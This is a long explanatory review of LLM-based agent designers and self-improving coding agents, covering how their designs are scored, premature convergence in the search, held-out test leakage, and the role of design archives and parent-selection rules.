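# Premature convergence in self-improving LLM agent designers, and whether validation gains hold on held-out tests

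## What is an LLM agent designer, and how are its designs scored?

An LLM agent designer is a large language model (LLM) that writes designs for AI agents, receives their scores on a set of tasks, and uses those scores to write the next designs. It takes over work that engineers do. A language model on its own only turns text into text. To make it fix a bug in a software project or solve a long puzzle, engineers surround it with code that composes its prompts, runs the tools it requests, stores what it has found, and decides when to stop. The model and this code together form an agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the surrounding code a scaffold, consisting of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and notes that others now call it a harness. "Agent design" means the same thing.

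The design can matter as much as the model. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a minimal harness around the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and changed only the harness. The share of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line jobs, rose from 15.1% to 36.0%. Both figures include the tasks that had guided the changes.

### From one design to a loop

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) includes a short example, a Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. The function first prompts a model to think step by step and solve the task. It then sends the answer back to the same model, with instructions to act as a critic and point out possible errors, or to output "True" if the answer is certainly right. If the model outputs "True", the function returns the answer. Otherwise it adds the criticism to the prompt and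 has the model try again, for at most five rounds.

To improve this agent, an engineer could reword the critic's instruction, raise the limit of five, or replace the critic with a majority vote over five independent answers. Each variant is a different agent design, written in a few lines of text. The model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, stay the same. Because language models write code well, a model can also produce these variants.

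El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, call the resulting loop "sample-evaluate-iterate". It starts from an archive of a few existing designs and their scores. A program copies some or all of the archive into a prompt for the meta agent, which is the language model that does the designing, together with its own instructions and tools. The meta agent responds with a new design, called the candidate. The program runs the candidate on a fixed set of tasks, marks the answers, stores the candidate with its scores, and writes the next prompt. If a candidate modifies one particular earlier design, that design is its parent. Some systems build on a single current design, the incumbent, and a candidate must beat it to replace it. Many recent systems also diagnose problems before proposing a design. In the four-stage cycle described in *Harnesses That Improve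 Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), the system looks for recurring failures in the records of earlier runs, then proposes, validates and deploys a change.

### Search space, search algorithm, evaluation function

Hu and colleagues treat all this as an optimisation problem with three parts, and most later work fits their division.

An agent designer's search space is the set of designs it can express. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system as a combination of control flow, underlying models, context (prompts and memory) and tools. An agent designer usually keeps the model fixed and varies some or all of the other parts. The parts it can vary limit the designs it can find. Promptbreeder, an early system, changes only prompts, so it can't find an agent with a different sequence of steps, however long it runs. Hu and colleagues let the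 meta agent write Python, which can in principle express any agent.

The search algorithm determines which designs the system tries, and in what order. It has to divide a limited number of attempts between refining designs that already score well (exploitation) and trying designs unlike them (exploration). Too much exploration wastes attempts on bad ideas, while too much exploitation can leave the search at a local optimum, which is a design that every small change makes worse even though a quite different design would score higher. Premature convergence occurs when a search settles on a narrow family of designs while clearly better ones are attainable.

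The evaluation function turns a candidate's runs into a number. *HarnessFlow* (2026) has the usual form:

s(h | D) = the average, over tasks (x, y) in D, of r(Agent(m, h, x), y)

Here h is the harness, m the model, x a task, y its reference answer, and r the reward for the agent's output, often simply 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, the program runs the tasks repeatedly and averages the results. The score can also include cost, speed or safety. The difficult term is D, because people who build agents want a high average on tasks the agent has not yet met, but the loop has only a finite set of tasks. Hu and colleagues describe accuracy on such a set as a simple method for estimating performance on unseen data. How good that estimate is after a search has raised the accuracy is a large, separate question.

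### Meta Agent Search on the ARC puzzles

Hu and colleagues' algorithm built on this scheme, Meta Agent Search, is a useful example because it has few steps and its prompts are public. They first tried it on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles from 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Hu and colleagues used only grids of at most five by five cells, with 20 puzzles for validation and 60 for testing. The agents had to write the rule as code, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference grid exactly. GPT-4o wrote the agent designs, and GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model, ran them.

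The search begins with an archive of seed designs. For ARC, these were five hand-made designs, including plain step-by-step reasoning, a majority vote over several answers, the critic loop described above, and a debate between several copies of the model. In each iteration, GPT-4o received the whole archive with its scores, the code for a small agent-writing framework, and a request to maximise performance by proposing "interestingly new agents". It returned its reasoning, a name for the design, and the code for one function.

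GPT-4o then went through two rounds of self-reflection. In the first, it compared its proposal with the archive, replaced the proposal if it judged it not to be innovative, and looked for mistakes and possible improvements. In the second, it revised the code again using a list of typical implementation errors. Both rounds took place before the candidate was scored, so GPT-4o checked the design for novelty and correctness without seeing how it failed in use. This reflection also supplied most of the pressure to explore. The algorithm has no numerical measure of novelty, so it prompts GPT-4o for novel designs and relies on GPT-4o to judge whether they are novel.

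The program then scored the candidate by running it five times on each of the 20 validation puzzles, so solving one puzzle every time added five percentage points to the score. If the code crashed, GPT-4o read the error message and repaired it, up to five times. The program then stored the candidate and its score in the archive, regardless of the score. Each run had 25 iterations. Search and evaluation together cost about 500 dollars, most of it for GPT-3.5's answers during scoring.

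The results are dated now, but they started a line of research. The best discovered agent solved 13.7% of the test puzzles with GPT-3.5, against 8.0% for the best hand-made design. Each was scored on five attempts at each of 60 puzzles, so the difference is about 41 right answers in 300 against 24, and the paper's 95% intervals (plus or minus 3.9 and 3.2 points) overlap. On four question-answering benchmarks, with 30 iterations each, the lead over the best hand-made design was 14.4 points in mathematics and 13.6 in reading comprehension, but under four points in science and in general knowledge.

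In the ARC search, a design from iteration 3 generated several answers, refined them and combined the best, and it became a template for many later designs. Ideas about varied feedback, expert reviewers and human-like criticism appeared in iterations 5, 11 and 12, and the winning design combined all three. Its printed code appears to contain a mistake. To remove repetition, it splits the collected feedback into single words, keeps each distinct word once and joins them in arbitrary order, so the model that revises the answer receives jumbled words instead of the reviewers' sentences. The design still scored highest, and the loop tests working designs only by their score.

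The pseudocode of Meta Agent Search returns the entire archive of discovered agents and has no rule for picking a winner. For ARC, Hu and colleagues ran all discovered agents on the 60 test puzzles and carried forward to other models the three "with the best test accuracy". The 13.7% figure is for the first of these. The test puzzles therefore did not influence the search, but they did influence which agents appear in the headline comparison, and choosing agents this way tends to inflate the winner's score. El and colleagues, who re-ran the method on the four question-answering benchmarks, avoided this by picking the agent with the best score on the tasks used in the search and only then looking at its score on the other tasks. *HarnessFlow* uses the same protocol. This does not mean that the ARC gain was spurious, but its size is uncertain because Hu and colleagues do not report the test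 accuracy of the agent that validation alone would have chosen.

### Designers that redesign themselves

In Meta Agent Search, the designer never changes. GPT-4o gets the same instructions for the first candidate and the twenty-fifth, and only the archive in its prompt grows. For that reason, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, do not count it as self-improving. In their own system, SICA, the same agent does the tasks and designs the next version. SICA can work on itself because it is a coding agent and an agent's design is code. In each round, the best agent in the archive reads through the archive, decides on an improvement and edits its own codebase. A better file-editing tool then helps both on the benchmark and in the next round of editing, and the hope is that such gains compound.

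SICA chooses its best agent by a weighted score. Half the weight goes to the benchmark score and a quarter each to low cost and short running time, with a penalty for tasks that run past five minutes. Over 15 iterations, the share of problems solved rose from 17% to 53% on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from software projects. The run cost about $7,000 and mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Progress was uneven, with agent 13 solving 27%, agent 14 solving 53%, and agent 15, the last one, solving 51%. The scores that guided the search came from the same 50 tasks and three other benchmarks.

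Other systems in this class include the Darwin Gödel Machine, which also rewrites its own code, and Zhang and colleagues' Self-Harness, in which the model proposes changes to the harness it is running under. A poor edit is riskier in these systems because it can also impair the agent that has to make the next one. Like fixed designers, self-improving designers depend on a set of tasks to judge which designs are better.

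### Which tasks are really held out

Machine learning tasks are divided by standard practice into three sets. A system learns from the training set, the validation set is used to compare versions of the system, and the test set is held back until the end. In agent design, the meta agent reads records from the training tasks, and validation scores determine which candidate is selected. The test tasks are used for neither purpose. *ADIAS* (2026), a system that designs agents for interactive environments, divides its tasks similarly. The candidate with the highest validation score is run on the test set, and its test score is the final result.

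Few papers stick to these names. Hu and colleagues, El and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, *MemoHarness* (2026) and *ActiveSaddler* (2026) all score candidates on tasks whose results affect the outcome, but each uses a different term for those tasks.

| Work | Its name for the tasks | What the scores on them affect |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | validation | the archive that later prompts contain |
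| El and colleagues | training | the archive and the choice of the final agent |
| *MemoHarness* | search | later proposals and the final choice, with lower token use as tiebreaker |
| *ActiveSaddler* | development | the choice among candidates and checks for regressions |
| Zhang and colleagues | held-in and held-out | whether an edit enters the harness |

The last row is the most likely to mislead, because Self-Harness uses its held-out tasks to select edits. The model that proposes edits reads records only from the held-in tasks, which keeps it from writing a fix for a particular held-out task. But the program accepts an edit only if the pass rate rises on at least one of the held-in and held-out sets and falls on neither. Zhang and colleagues report that MiniMax M2.5 went from 40.5% to 61.9% on the same held-out tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that were used to select the edits.

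A task is held out only if a different result on it could not have changed the designs proposed or the one finally chosen, whatever the task set is called. Tasks whose scores decide which candidates stay form the selection set, and a task can also influence the search by shaping the proposals. This influence can be indirect. In *VERSE* (2026), an optimiser for coding harnesses, the meta agent receives a short summary of its validation results after each round, including which tasks its latest edit fixed or broke. The final harness is also chosen by validation score. The paper therefore warns that validation accuracy can overstate test accuracy, and it measures final performance on two other sets, one of 108 tasks much like those used in the search and one of 107 newer tasks, most of them in other programming languages.

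When a designer's scores rise and then level off, it is unclear whether the search stopped too soon, and whether the winning design would keep its lead on tasks that weren't used to produce or choose it. There is some evidence that searches may have stopped too soon. Robeyns and colleagues noticed that SICA's first ideas strongly influenced its later ones, so a weak early suggestion, such as a fixation on caching open files, tended to make later suggestions worse. Hu and colleagues ran Meta Agent Search in mathematics with an empty archive instead of hand-made seeds, and the resulting agent scored 67.5%, against 53.4% with the seeds. The seeded search did better in the other three subjects, and the paper's error margins cover variation in testing a finished agent, not variation between searches. Still, the same meta agent could evidently produce a far better mathematics design than the seeded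 search had found.

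## How can a search that stalled early be told from one that has finished?

The usual record of a search is a curve of the best score so far against the number of candidates tried. When the curve flattens, the search may have stalled early or finished, and the curve alone doesn't show which. The run with an empty archive happened to settle this for Hu and colleagues' mathematics search, but usually only the curve is available.

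A flat score curve has at least four possible explanations. The current best agent may be about as good as the task allows. The search may have narrowed to variants of one idea and left better ones untried. Candidates may still be improving, but by less than the noise. An agent that solves half of a 50-task selection set has a standard error of up to seven points on a single pass, so a real gain of three points is easy to miss. Finally, the model may have ended the search on its own judgment that the work was finished.

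Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, recorded two sets of runs with similar curves. In one, GPT-5.4 chose four nodes in a dolphin social network so that their average state would track that of the whole network. In the other, Claude Sonnet 5 designed molecules. In both, progress stopped with about three-quarters of the budget unspent on average. The dolphin network is small enough to score all 557,845 possible node sets, and the chosen sets came within 1% of the best possible error on average. The molecules averaged 3.98 on a scale that ends at 5, although an earlier study had found one that scored 4.70. Only these outside comparisons show that the dolphin search had finished and the molecule search had stalled.

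The loops in this work have the same structure as an agent designer, but their candidates were molecules, sets of network nodes and GPU kernels (programs for graphics processors) rather than agent designs. Applying the results to agent designers is therefore an inference.

### Candidates and principles

Ran and colleagues distinguish a candidate, one concrete solution with a score, from a principle, the design idea that a family of candidates shares. One of their tasks was to write fast code for attention, the step in which a language model looks back over earlier text. One principle is to pad the stored data into a single large matrix multiplication. Another is to cut the data into blocks, process them in parallel and merge the partial results. Dozens of kernels can follow either principle and differ only in tile size. In agent design, a majority vote over five answers and one over seven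 would be two candidates that share one principle.

They model the next proposal as a draw in two steps. Given the history H of the search, the optimiser picks a principle k and then a candidate x that follows it:

q(x | H) = Σ P(k | H) · q(x | k, H), summed over all principles k

Principle-level collapse is a form of premature convergence in which the distribution over principles, P(k | H), concentrates on a few principles and stops changing, even though the candidates can keep changing.

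Nobody can observe P(k | H) directly. As a stand-in, Ran and colleagues label the best candidates found so far by principle and compute an effective count:

N_eff = exp(−Σ p ln p)

p is the share of those candidates that follow a given principle, and the sum runs over the principles. Suppose 49 of 50 candidates follow one principle and the remaining candidate follows another. The shares are 0.98 and 0.02, the two terms are about 0.020 and 0.078, and N_eff is exp(0.098), or about 1.1. If the candidates split 25 and 25, each term is about 0.347 and N_eff is exactly 2. A plain count of principles would be two in both cases, so it would not show that nearly all the candidates in the first case follow the same principle.

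Measures of variety among candidates can miss the collapse entirely. When GPT-4o designed molecules, 83% of its proposals were new, yet the 50 best had an effective count of 1.06 scaffolds (core ring structures). On the kernel tasks, for three of the four main models, the text of the ten fastest programs varied considerably, but nearly all ten divided the computation in the same way.

### The three conditions and their thresholds

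A run counts as strong support for collapse only if its best solution falls well short of one that somebody has already attained, its best score almost stopped improving with at least 30% of the planned budget left, and its best candidates follow few principles. If the gap is small, the verdict is "not established", no matter how long the plateau or how narrow the search. A large gap with only one of the other two conditions usually counts as limited support.

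| | Molecules | Residence-hall network | GPU kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | one molecule | five of 217 nodes | one source file |
| Budget | 5,000 | 10,850 | 200 per task |
| Stand-in for the principle | scaffold | nodes that recur in the chosen sets | way of splitting up the computation |
| Candidates labelled | best 50 | best 50 | fastest 10 |
| Reference | best molecule from 100 earlier runs | best published set | expert library kernel on the same GPU |
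| Large gap | score below 4.3 (reference 4.70) | at least twice the reference error | at least twice the expert's running time |
| Narrow | N_eff of 3 or less | N_eff of about 32 nodes or less | N_eff of 2 or less |
| Plateau | later gains of at most 0.01 | later error reduction of at most 1% | later gains of at most 10% of the remaining gap |

The network cutoff looks generous because Ran and colleagues set it at four times the lowest possible effective count. Each candidate contains five nodes and the 50 sets must all differ, so the effective count must be at least 8.

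The references are known solutions, and only the one for the dolphin network is a proven optimum. The molecular reference deserves some caution. It comes from Ran's earlier work with ExLLM, an evolutionary optimiser that was also used for most of the runs under test, and it is the best result of 100 runs, so a single run will often fall short of it by chance. The threshold of 4.3 allows for some of this.

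Ran and colleagues call the cutoffs working thresholds and do not derive them from theory. Some classifications were decided by small margins. One molecular run ended with an effective count of 3.010 against a limit of 3, and another had 29.5% of its budget left instead of 30%. For the kernel runs, they varied the settings one at a time. The default settings classified 49 of 82 runs as collapsed, and changing the limit on the effective count to 1.5 or 3 gave 47 or 50, so the definition of "narrow" made little difference for these runs. The definition of a long plateau mattered more, since the number of collapsed runs fell from 55 to 36 as the required unspent budget rose from 20% to 50%.

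### How often the runs collapsed

Of the 161 runs that Ran and colleagues could assess, 55.3% met all three conditions, which counts as strong support for premature convergence, and 78.3% had at least limited support. The lower figure is the better estimate of how common premature convergence was, because a run can have limited support with only a gap and a plateau, and no evidence of narrowing. Strong support was about equally common in runs on molecules (23 of 40), the residence-hall network (13 of 25) and kernels (53 of 96).

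The molecular runs show the pattern most clearly. In the 20 runs that paired ExLLM with its four main models, the average effective scaffold count fell from about 40 to between 1.2 and 2.6, depending on the model, and every run finished below 4.3. On the kernels, GPT-5.4 met all three conditions in 17 of 20 runs, but Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 6 of 20. On one attention task, Sonnet's kernels ran faster than the expert's.

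The test has to include the gap because a monitor that flagged every narrow search would also flag successful ones, as two control tasks excluded from the percentages show. On the dolphin network, the best node sets drew on few nodes and progress stopped early, but the average error for every optimiser and model was within 5% of the optimum. On RMSNorm, a simple normalisation step in language models, 24 of 25 runs narrowed to at most two ways of computing it, yet all 25 produced kernels more than twice as fast as the expert's.

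### Why a narrow search stays narrow

Part of the explanation is how well a new idea performs on its first attempt. Ran and colleagues found 186 cases where a kernel run tried a new way of splitting up the computation, and counted how many more kernels of that kind the run then wrote. If the first attempt beat the run's current best kernel, the median was 59 more. If it was up to twice as slow, the median was 5. If it was slower still, the median was 1, and the run never tried 36% of those ideas again.

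Weak first attempts were a poor guide to what an idea could achieve. The expert's approach appeared as a new idea 18 times. It started out slower than the incumbent in 16 of those cases, but in 11 of the 18 it went on to produce the fastest kernel of the run. These are correlations, and a model may drop an idea because it cannot implement it well. But the results are consistent with a simple explanation, that the incumbent has been refined over many rounds while a new idea is compared with it after only one.

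When a search has narrowed, written notes can keep it narrow. ExLLM keeps a short summary of its experience and feeds it back to the model. On the residence-hall network, DeepSeek V4 Flash added a rule to this summary allowing only eight of the 217 nodes, and GPT-5.4 added an instruction to keep node 143 fixed.

A search can also converge without selection. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a language model alter a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, without using scores. The programs steered an agent around a grid, and the researchers reduced each to a skeleton that keeps its control flow and drops details such as "left" or "right". In 87% of the chains, over 93% of the changes led back to a skeleton that had already appeared. Classical random mutation, which replaces a random part of the program, showed no comparable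 convergence. The model saw only the current program at each step, so it had no record of the earlier ones. A meta agent that reads an archive has that record, but it starts with the same bias towards familiar forms.

An optimiser that keeps an explicit list of principles can also get stuck. PiEvo, another optimiser in Ran and colleagues' comparison, revises its written principles when results differ from its statistical model's predictions. If a direction performs badly but as predicted, nothing triggers a revision, and PiEvo can continue with it. In one molecular run, progress stopped with 74% of the budget left and the best score 0.8 below the reference, and 90% of the last 1,000 proposals pursued large ring structures. PiEvo's best molecules still had an effective count of about 31 scaffolds on average, so Ran and colleagues also examined its written principles. They counted the search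 as narrow, despite the varied scaffolds, if one strategy accounted for at least half of the late proposals, with few revisions and no new direction.

### Attempts to widen the search

On the molecular task, Ran and colleagues tried five ways to add variety to a narrow search: a higher sampling temperature (1.3, which makes the model's output more random), proposals that ignore existing candidates, web search, two models proposing together, and a system that combines several models with reinforcement learning. Of these 65 runs, 53.8% still met all three conditions and 73.8% had at least limited support. Four runs scored above 4.6.

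Ran and colleagues describe the benefits as "limited and inconsistent", which is fair for the scores. ExLLM averaged 4.03 unaided and 4.11 with web search, and the best alternative, the system with reinforcement learning, averaged 4.29. The collapse counts changed more. Unaided ExLLM met all three conditions in 16 of 20 runs, against 9 of 20 with web search. For the three models also run at the higher temperature, the count fell from 13 of 15 to 8 of 15. These counts are rough, with only five runs per model, but they suggest that variety can break up a collapse without leading to better scores. Eight of the 17 runs classed as "not established" still ended below 4.3.

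All of these changes applied from the first proposal, so the comparison tests whether they prevent stalling. To see whether a stalled search could recover, Ran and colleagues gave ExLLM a hint after it had used 40% of its budget. The hint described the kind of structure found in the reference solutions, without naming any molecule. DeepSeek's average rose from 4.00 to 4.70, equal to the reference, and Sonnet's rose from 3.98 to 4.49. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 did not improve. A hint at the start raised GPT-5.4 to 4.26, but Qwen3.5 ended slightly lower than with no hint.

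DeepSeek's result is the best evidence that the unaided runs had stopped too soon, because every hinted run, with the same model and budget, reached a solution that the unaided runs had missed. That consistency also addresses the concern about comparing single runs with the best of a hundred. The hint moved the search to a better region without needing to broaden it, and the final molecules were still concentrated, with an effective count of 2.4 scaffolds.

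The kernel results are more mixed. Starting with a general warning that the search might have settled on one approach improved 28 of 48 runs and made 12 worse. Naming the expert's strategy improved 14 of 46 and made 21 worse, and adding an outline of the implementation improved 20 and made 15 worse. A model may adopt a better idea and still write slow code for it, so a failed hint does not prove that the original search had finished. A successful hint is strong evidence that the search had stalled early. Hints that name a strategy also require someone to know a better solution already, so they are more useful for diagnosing a stalled search than for fixing it.

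### When the model decides to stop

A search can also end because the model declares it finished. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted new versions, tried them in test conversations, and then adopted a draft or declared that it had finished. There was no outside score. Each model ran three times under each of three instructions: one that set no goal, one to make itself happier, and one to improve itself.

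| Runs that the model ended itself | No goal | Own happiness | Improvement | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |
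| All models | 15 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 31 of 54 |

Stopping depended more on the model than on the objective, although the objective clearly mattered for Grok-4 and GPT-5.1. Models that kept revising did not necessarily improve their prompts. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions, and it still did not stop. In a blind comparison, the model judged answers written under an old prompt and under its replacement, and a preference counted only if it held when the order of the answers was swapped. GPT-4o had no stable preference in any of 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1 preferred the older prompt in 8 of 18 and the newer in 3. Claude Opus preferred the newer prompt in 7 of 10, mostly because of the first version it wrote. None of the 631 notes and justifications from the improvement runs mentioned that a difference between two drafts might be due to chance.

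The study cannot establish whether any of the models stopped at the right moment, because it has no external benchmark and the judge in the blind comparison was the same model that had written the prompts. It ran each combination only three times, and each provider's hidden default instructions may account for part of the difference between models. Most of the runs in which the model never chose to stop ended at a limit of 20 versions, and Grok-4's improvement runs ended when they exceeded its context window. In an agent designer with a fixed number of iterations, the model usually cannot choose when to stop. Where it can, its declaration that nothing is left to improve is weak evidence that the search has finished.

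### Applying the test to agent designs

The label for the principle is the hardest part to carry over. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (Cadet, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) offers one solution. Its meta agent, GPT-5.4, built workflows for logic puzzles out of six patterns, such as a chain of steps, a debate, or a document to which several agents add in turn. A program can read these patterns directly from the code. The researchers also kept all 28,568 executable workflows from 1,701 searches, the kind of record an effective count requires. Most optimisers keep only the winning workflow.

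The patterns capture differences that matter for the score. In searches set aside for checking, workflows with a shared document solved a median of 13.5 percentage points more than workflows without one. But longer and more specific prompts were also associated with a difference of 11.8 points, so labels based on patterns alone would miss a search whose prompts had become less varied. Designs in free-form Python have no ready-made patterns. For the kernels, Ran and colleagues had a language model sort each program blind into one of six to nine approaches, and a similar list could work for agents. El and colleagues need no list because they compare designs by which questions they answer correctly. Under their measure, though, high-scoring agents look alike because they succeed on the same questions.

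The reference should be the best known design that uses the same underlying model on the same tasks, at a similar cost per task. A weak reference hides how far a search fell short. On one navigation puzzle in Cadet and colleagues' collection, a single call to GPT-5.4 solved 10% of the instances, while the workflows averaged 89% with smaller models. Almost any search on that puzzle would appear to have finished if it were compared with the single call.

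Published designs can supply both the labels and the reference. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When AI Designs AI* for machine-learning methods, such as image classifiers and forecasting models. They collected 327 human entries across six tasks, divided the methods for each task into modules, and recorded the choice made in each module. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. Of the methods that AI agents wrote, 96.8% fitted into the space built from human work, and nearly half matched a human method exactly. The agents equalled or beat the best human result in 10 of 72 configurations. Published agents for a coding benchmark could be used the same way, with modules for planning, tools, memory and checking.

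If nobody has published a strong design, the best result from many independent searches can be used instead, as it was for the molecules. That result needs to be rescored on other tasks, because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. In a very small search space, testing every design may be possible.

Noise and short runs are a bigger problem in agent searches than they were in molecule searches. An agent design's score varies between evaluations, unlike a molecule's, so one lucky score for the incumbent can create a plateau by itself. The incumbent and its closest rivals need to be scored repeatedly before anyone calls a plateau. Ran and colleagues did not judge kernel runs with fewer than 20 valid kernels. Hu and colleagues' searches had only 25 or 30 iterations, so 30% of the budget is eight or nine candidates at most.

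By these standards, Hu and colleagues' seeded mathematics search meets one condition, the large gap. Finding out whether it had also narrowed and reached a lasting plateau would require labels for its designs and a considerably longer run.

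## Does keeping an archive of earlier designs prevent stalling?

In the kernel runs that Ran and colleagues studied, a new idea that started out slower than the current best usually got only a few more attempts, even if it could eventually have become the fastest. The standard remedy in agent design is to keep weak designs in the archive and sometimes use one as the parent of the next candidate.

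Keeping an archive seems to help compared with always editing the most recent design. There is much less evidence that it beats the simpler rule of always editing the best design so far. Some searches that kept an archive still stalled.

### How a search gets trapped

A search that always edits its latest design has no protection against a bad edit, which is especially risky in a self-improving designer.

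A search that always edits its best design avoids this, because a worse child never becomes a parent. But it also can't build on a change that lowers the score before later edits raise it. Suppose an agent solves 30% of its tasks and rewrites whole files whenever it edits code. The search gives it a tool for editing single lines, which would eventually work better, but the first version has bugs and the score drops to 25%. The search goes back to the 30% agent and never fixes the bugs. With an archive, the 25% agent remains available, and a later edit can repair the tool and perhaps raise the score to 40%.

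In Meta Agent Search, GPT-4o uses the archive only as reading material. In the systems below, the next edit starts from code in the archive, and what else the meta agent should read is a separate question.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known system of this kind is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) tests each change on a coding benchmark instead.

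The search starts with a single coding agent that has two tools, one to run shell commands and one to view and edit files. In each iteration, the program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children. The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes one feature to add. It then receives the proposal as an ordinary coding task and implements it in its own code. The program tests the resulting child on 10 tasks and, if the child can still edit code, on 50 more. Every child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

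Over 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the score on 50 tasks rose from 14% to 38%. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later search of the same type raised the Polyglot score of a much newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3%. The older search's scores are now dated, but the path it took is still informative.

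The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their own parents. A search that edited only the best design would have discarded both. The lower scores may be partly noise, though. An agent that solves 20% of 60 tasks has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a child can easily score below its parent without being worse. If that happened here, the archive helped by keeping good designs that scored low by chance, not by letting the search reach a better design through weaker ones.

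Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions. The first kept the archive but fixed the meta agent, so the initial agent wrote every modification. Its scores rose early, but the gains quickly tapered off. The second had no archive and always edited the latest version that could still edit code, so one poor modification made later improvements harder. The full system beat both versions on both benchmarks. The first version's results suggest that an archive alone may not prevent stalling, since that version had every earlier design available.

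The 50% score and the two dips come from a single SWE-bench run, which took about two weeks. Repeating such a search would cost upwards of $22,000, according to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026). Four runs of SIFT, the paper's own cheaper method, produced agents that solved between 32.0% and 35.6% of Polyglot with the same models, suggesting that luck can shift scores by a few points. One run per method can therefore reveal a search that barely improves on its starting design, but it can't establish a difference of three or four points between methods.

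### How the parent is chosen

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, extended the Darwin Gödel Machine and set out a similar parent-selection rule in full. For an agent i with score a_i and n_i working children:

midpoint = the average of the three highest scores in the archive

s_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 · (a_i − midpoint)))

w_i = s_i / (1 + n_i)

The second line is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps scores far below the midpoint to nearly 0 and scores far above it to nearly 1. The third line reduces the weight of agents that already have children. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

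Suppose the archive holds an initial agent A, which scores 0.50, and its two children B and C, which score 0.40 and 0.30. The midpoint is 0.40.

| Agent | Score | Children | Sigmoid s | Weight w | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 2 | 0.731 | 0.244 | 24% |
| B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 49% |
| C | 0.30 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 27% |

A search that always edits the best design would edit A for a third time. Under this rule, the next parent is one of the two weaker children about three times in four. Much weaker agents can still become parents but rarely will, because the midpoint rises with the best scores and an agent 0.4 below the midpoint has a sigmoid value of only 0.018.

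Dividing by the number of children spreads the edits over more agents, but the rule doesn't measure how much those agents differ. Ten near-copies without children all count as unexplored. Such near-copies may be common. *Harmony Harness* (2026) pooled 137 stored agent variants from 34 runs and grouped those with nearly the same code. The paper's threshold gave nine groups, but the count depends heavily on that choice, and stricter thresholds gave 30 and 112. Still, the edits rarely changed the control structure, even though the variants' labels covered all 17 mechanisms on the paper's list. An archive can therefore look varied by its labels while most of its code follows a few patterns.

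### Five runs with and without an archive

A hyperagent is one editable program that contains both the agent that does the tasks and the meta agent that writes the modifications, so the search can also change how it writes modifications. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that turns test logs into a proposal was fixed, and its instructions were specific to coding.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran each version of their system five times for 100 iterations, on two tasks at once. In paper review, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot rewards, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. The agent wrote rewards for walking during the search, and for raising the robot's torso as high as possible in the final test.

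| Version | Paper review, median test score (95% interval) | Robot rewards, median test score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |
| Fixed meta agent, with archive | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.213 (0.180 to 0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.560) | 0.116 (0.0 to 0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.510) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.090) |
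| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570 to 0.650) | 0.348 (0.305 to 0.385) |

The intervals come from resampling, and they are wide because there were only five runs. With so few runs, the interval for a median stretches roughly from the worst run to the best. The intervals therefore suggest that on paper review, the best run without an archive scored about 0.56 and the worst run of the full system scored 0.59. On robot rewards, the corresponding scores were 0.348 and 0.355. The full system was significantly better than both reduced versions on both tasks, but a good run without an archive could score almost as high as a poor run with one.

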